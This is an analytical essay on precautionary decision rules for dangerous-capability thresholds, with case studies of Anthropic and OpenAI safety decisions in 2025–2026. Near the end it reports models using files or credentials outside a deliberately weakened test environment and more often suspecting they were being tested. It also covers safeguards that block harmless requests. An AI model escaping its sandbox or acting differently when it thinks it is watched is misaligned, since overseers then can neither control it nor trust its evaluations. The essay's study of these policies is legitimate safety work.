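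Suppose again that a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon somewhere between 20 and 80 hours, and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale. It is then as likely to lie between 20 and 40 hours as between 40 and 80. A model at 30 hours, after allowances for elicitation and measurement error, has crossed the threshold with probability:

log(30 ÷ 20) ÷ log(80 ÷ 20) ≈ 29%

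If missing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as applying needless safeguards, the developer should apply safeguards when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. The 30-hour model is far above that cutoff. The table shows how the cutoff changes with that ratio.

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of needless safeguards | Act above this probability | Act at this horizon |
|---|---|---|
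| 1 | 50% | 40 hours |
| 3 | 25% | 28.3 hours |
| 10 | 9% | 22.7 hours |
| 50 | 2% | 20.6 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 20.0 hours |

Once a miss is ten times as bad as needless safeguards, raising that ratio further barely changes the decision, partly because the example assumes that danger cannot begin below 20 hours. If the experts' estimates instead follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with a 5% chance that danger begins below 20 hours and a 5% chance that it begins above 80, a ratio of 50 means acting at 16.8 hours and a ratio of 1,000 means acting at 10.9. For the worst harms, the decision depends heavily on possibilities that experts consider very unlikely and know least about.

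One objection is that the range, C1 and C2 are all guesses, and experts disagree about them. The range summarises opinions about a threshold nobody has observed. C1 includes lost revenue and the medical research that a cautious model refuses to help with, and C2 depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how many people those attacks would kill.

Some of this disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If a miss is 50 times as bad as needless safeguards, anyone who gives the first group of experts even a 7% chance of being right should add safeguards to the 30-hour model. This holds even for a sceptic who thinks danger probably begins between 100 and 400 hours, because 7% of the group's 29% estimate is still about a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, which is enough to justify safeguards. People can also disagree about exactly how much worse a miss is. If they accept the 29%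 estimate, they only need to agree that a miss is at least 2.4 times as bad as needless safeguards.

The objection is more serious when someone claims that missing a dangerous model would be almost infinitely bad. If a miss is a million times as bad as needless safeguards, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds one in a million, and no test can show that the chance is lower than that. The rule then requires safeguards for every model, including those that hardly anyone fears.

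The costs also fall on different people. The developer and its customers pay for needless safeguards, while most victims of an attack would be other people. If the developer expects to bear only a tenth of C2, it will compare costs of 1 and 5 and wait until the probability reaches 17%. In the first example, it would then act at 25.2 hours instead of 20.6, which is too late for everyone else even though it followed the rule correctly.

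### Precautionary decisions in 2025 and 2026

When Anthropic and OpenAI had to make such decisions, they explained them without giving probabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse and theft, called ASL-3. It had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons, but could no longer rule this out. The uplift evidence was hard to interpret because no one had shown whether the 2.5-fold improvement in planning that Vaccaro and colleagues list for the model was dangerous.

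The protections include classifiers, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had introduced them at a reasonable cost. By that account C1 was small, so even moderate doubt about the model was enough reason to act.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online, as High in biology. In February 2026 it treated the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that success in capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles, rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and OpenAI warned at the time that some of its upcoming models might reach High. Treating a model as High commits the company to the safeguards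 without requiring it to claim that the model has the ability.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how a developer can resolve such a doubt. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), evaluations from the first days of August and experts' assessments led the company to conclude on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day, while still testing the model. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

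OpenAI then looked for better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when a hardened browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

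On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, which requires a model to find and exploit flaws in "many" hardened critical systems. The announcement describes expert-led attacks on one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI still had to judge whether these results were enough to infer "many". But the new tests had made the question much easier, because evaluators can check directly whether an attack on real software works, while biology has no equivalent test that is safe to run.

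The order of OpenAI's steps fits the decision rule, because each safeguard has its own C1. Monitoring adds about a fifth to the cost of the computing it covers, so a fairly small chance of danger can justify it. Withholding a model's best cyber features from most customers costs more, and OpenAI announced that restriction only after it had the stronger evidence. But the early steps were also expensive. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 18 August a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still paused.

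Customers also bear part of the burden. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but for software that connects to the model directly, the task stops.

A developer can later reduce the number of harmless requests it blocks. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that its model Fable 5 blocked by about 85% because too many were harmless, but it continued to block requests about virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests and 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude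 Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust.

If so, C1 has fallen sharply, and the developer should now act at a lower probability of danger than before. But outsiders can't tell from a count of blocked requests whether a classifier has become more accurate or just more lenient. They would need to know how often it still stops a dangerous request.

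### When doubt was not enough

Anthropic has handled its higher biological threshold differently. In June 2026 it wrote that, as a precaution, it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, meaning significant help with known weapons. By September it judged that Mythos 5.1 does have them. It judged that both models fell short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but with less confidence than before. It still thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It released Fable 5.1, the widely available version of Mythos 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

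Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in 2025 because it was unsure whether a threshold had been crossed, but in 2026 it did not do the same when it was unsure about the next threshold, CB-2. The decision rule could justify both decisions if Anthropic thought a model was much less likely to have crossed CB-2, or if the additional safeguards were much more expensive. Anthropic did not publish a probability or a cost that would let readers check.

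Evidence on CB-2 is also slow to produce. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic relies on tests that take a lot of human work. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 was an RNA design task introduced in May.

The same question remained open for Mythos 5.2 in November. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which 27 of 32 participants thought they could not have finished their task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details were important.

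thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but complains that Anthropic doesn't explain what higher number would have changed its mind. The fixed baselines in the definitions, which are meant to stop small improvements from adding up unnoticed, only help if the developer also fixes a score.

thezvi disputes Anthropic's finding on automated research. The company had concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not meet that threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. A few days earlier, METR had put the speedup at about 1.9 times. METR's figure was for a somewhat later internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2. A best estimate of 1.9 makes the chance of a doubling a little less than even. On those odds, the decision rule favours acting if missing the threshold would be only slightly worse than acting needlessly. Anthropic's definition also requires that automation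 plausibly caused much of the speedup, which lowers the probability somewhat. The company declared the threshold met that same month, but on the basis of future models.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had described the underlying difficulty in February, when it published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to make a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

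The ambiguity did little harm within Anthropic, because the company introduced the safeguards anyway, but it did more damage to Anthropic's plans for the rest of the industry. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, it hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence that could persuade other developers and governments to act. A company has a weak case for asking competitors to slow down if it isn't sure whether its own model is dangerous.

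Anthropic mentions two other problems: governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for more dangerous models. The research organisation RAND has defined a security level, SL5, that would protect a model's weights against a top-priority operation by the most capable state hackers, but RAND described it in its report as "currently not possible". In the decision rule, C1 was modest for the safeguards of 2025 but may be enormous for the next set, because a developer that can't build them would have to stop.

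Anthropic considered defining the higher safeguards so that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It instead separated what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel weapons, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. Its much more demanding recommendation for the industry is that developers should show that misusing a model or stealing its weights could not make even well-funded groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

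Anthropic also replaced its lists of required controls for future models because it had come to see such lists as too rigid. It now wants a developer to make a strong argument that the risk is contained, by whatever means. Its first policy required a sixfold buffer between tests and dangerous capability, and set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation. Anthropic had already dropped both numbers in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

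Anthropic now relies heavily on two kinds of public document. A roadmap sets nonbinding goals for safety work, and Anthropic publicly grades its progress toward them. A risk report, due every three to six months, covers what the models can do, who might misuse them, how well the safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

The promise to delay became conditional. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the automated research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety. If all its close competitors have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. If at least one close competitor lacks strong safeguards, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. This last case is probably the most likely, and the one in which commercial pressure is greatest.

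### Whether to keep fixed thresholds

Developers could keep acting whenever they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. This doesn't require locating the threshold, and it is close to what the decision rule recommends when a miss would be far worse than a false alarm. But as models improve, developers can rule out less and less. Every leading model then triggers action, and the criterion no longer distinguishes between them.

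That is tolerable when the safeguard is a classifier that the developer can make more precise every few months, but much harder to accept when it is a halt in development. A company that halts on suspicion can expect to lose ground to competitors that wait for proof. If C1 rises from 1 to 10 while the loss from a miss stays at 50, the probability needed for action rises from 2% to 17%. A cautious developer facing expensive safeguards therefore needs better evidence, which it cannot get in the zone of ambiguity.

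Overall risk reports are meant to support decisions without a single deciding number. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on misaligned models on eight claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. It also lists ways the assessment could be wrong, including that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow. Such a report can account for how several capabilities work together, or for a safeguard that makes a dangerous capability hard to use, both of which are hard to do with a set of separate thresholds.

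But "low" and "very unlikely" are also thresholds, and they are less precise than a test score. A reader who disagrees with the conclusion can't point to a result that Anthropic had promised to act on. thezvi describes the whole process as gathering data and then going by "vibes", though he thinks it usually leads to good decisions. In Anthropic's defence, fixed thresholds needed the same kind of judgment, though it was less visible, and a long published argument at least gives critics something to examine.

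Anthropic's most demanding commitments still depend on a threshold that it has found difficult to define, the one for automated research. Both of its conditional promises to delay apply only to a model that has crossed that threshold, as does the requirement for outside review of a heavily redacted report.

A developer can also concede that its model is dangerous and argue that the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI did this with Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days after the Critical finding, on the grounds that the company had significantly strengthened its protections. With this approach, the developer doesn't have to determine whether the model is just above or just below the threshold, and evaluators can test a safeguard by attacking it directly, without needing a harmless stand-in for a weapon.

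Safeguards are hard to prove safe for the same reason models are: a more determined attacker may succeed where testers failed. Even at the 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI reported for Astra, someone who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. This isn't an estimate of the real risk, because real attempts aren't independent and an attacker also has to get past classifiers and account monitoring. But it shows why a high refusal rate is not sufficient by itself.

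Safeguards against misuse also do little once someone has stolen the weights. The developer still needs to know roughly how dangerous the model is, because protection that stops a student may not stop a government. Where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, the evidence may be getting less reliable. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. But the 5.2 models also more often suspected that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

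The researchers Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West object that developers set their own tolerances for risk. This objection applies to all these approaches, and a better test doesn't resolve it, because the developer still chooses p, C1 and C2 on behalf of people who never agreed to the risk.

In March 2025, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes. In May 2026, it revised CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, to cover models that could replace scarce specialists. The next month, it judged that Mythos 5 did not meet the revised threshold, while acknowledging that the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. That conclusion would have been hard to defend under the 2025 wording.

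Anthropic said it made the change to follow the actual threat more closely, and it may well be right that specialists are the main obstacle. The timing doesn't prove a commercial motive. The company also had less to gain from changing the threshold than it might seem, since its plan for a model past CB-2 mostly extends protections it already uses. But an outsider can't easily distinguish an honest correction from a convenient one. Anthropic could help by assessing each new model against both the old and new wording for a while. Its board has to approve changes to the policy and the company publishes a record of them, so outsiders can see what changed, but the decision is still made within the company.

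Developers acknowledge the pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom that makes the risks worse. He proposes a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts good practices attracts staff and customers, and competitors copy it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) replies that the "top" Anthropic aims for is still woefully inadequate, and that the company also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI.

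Outsiders can't easily check such sacrifices. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when the improvements are sufficient. Its author still believes the delay is real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

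The most direct reply to Khlaaf and West is to let someone other than the developer decide. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises the law that Amodei proposed in November. Government bodies or approved third parties would test and audit the most advanced models. Authorities could stop a company from training or using a model that had reached a given level of capability without the matching safety standards. The proposal, made nine months after Anthropic loosened its own thresholds, would bring back fixed ones, applied by a regulator. The regulator would be just as uncertain about where danger begins. It would not lose sales by acting early, though it might face political pressure not to act.

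Amodei also proposes a rule that depends much less on knowing what level of capability is dangerous. After a large advance in capability, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that still allows it to use the model for safety and security research. Someone still has to decide what counts as a large advance, but it is easier to compare a model with its predecessor than with a catastrophe that has never happened. The wait gives evaluators time for some of the slower tests, though 90 days would not have been enough for the laboratory trial of novices, because its results appeared six months after the last session.
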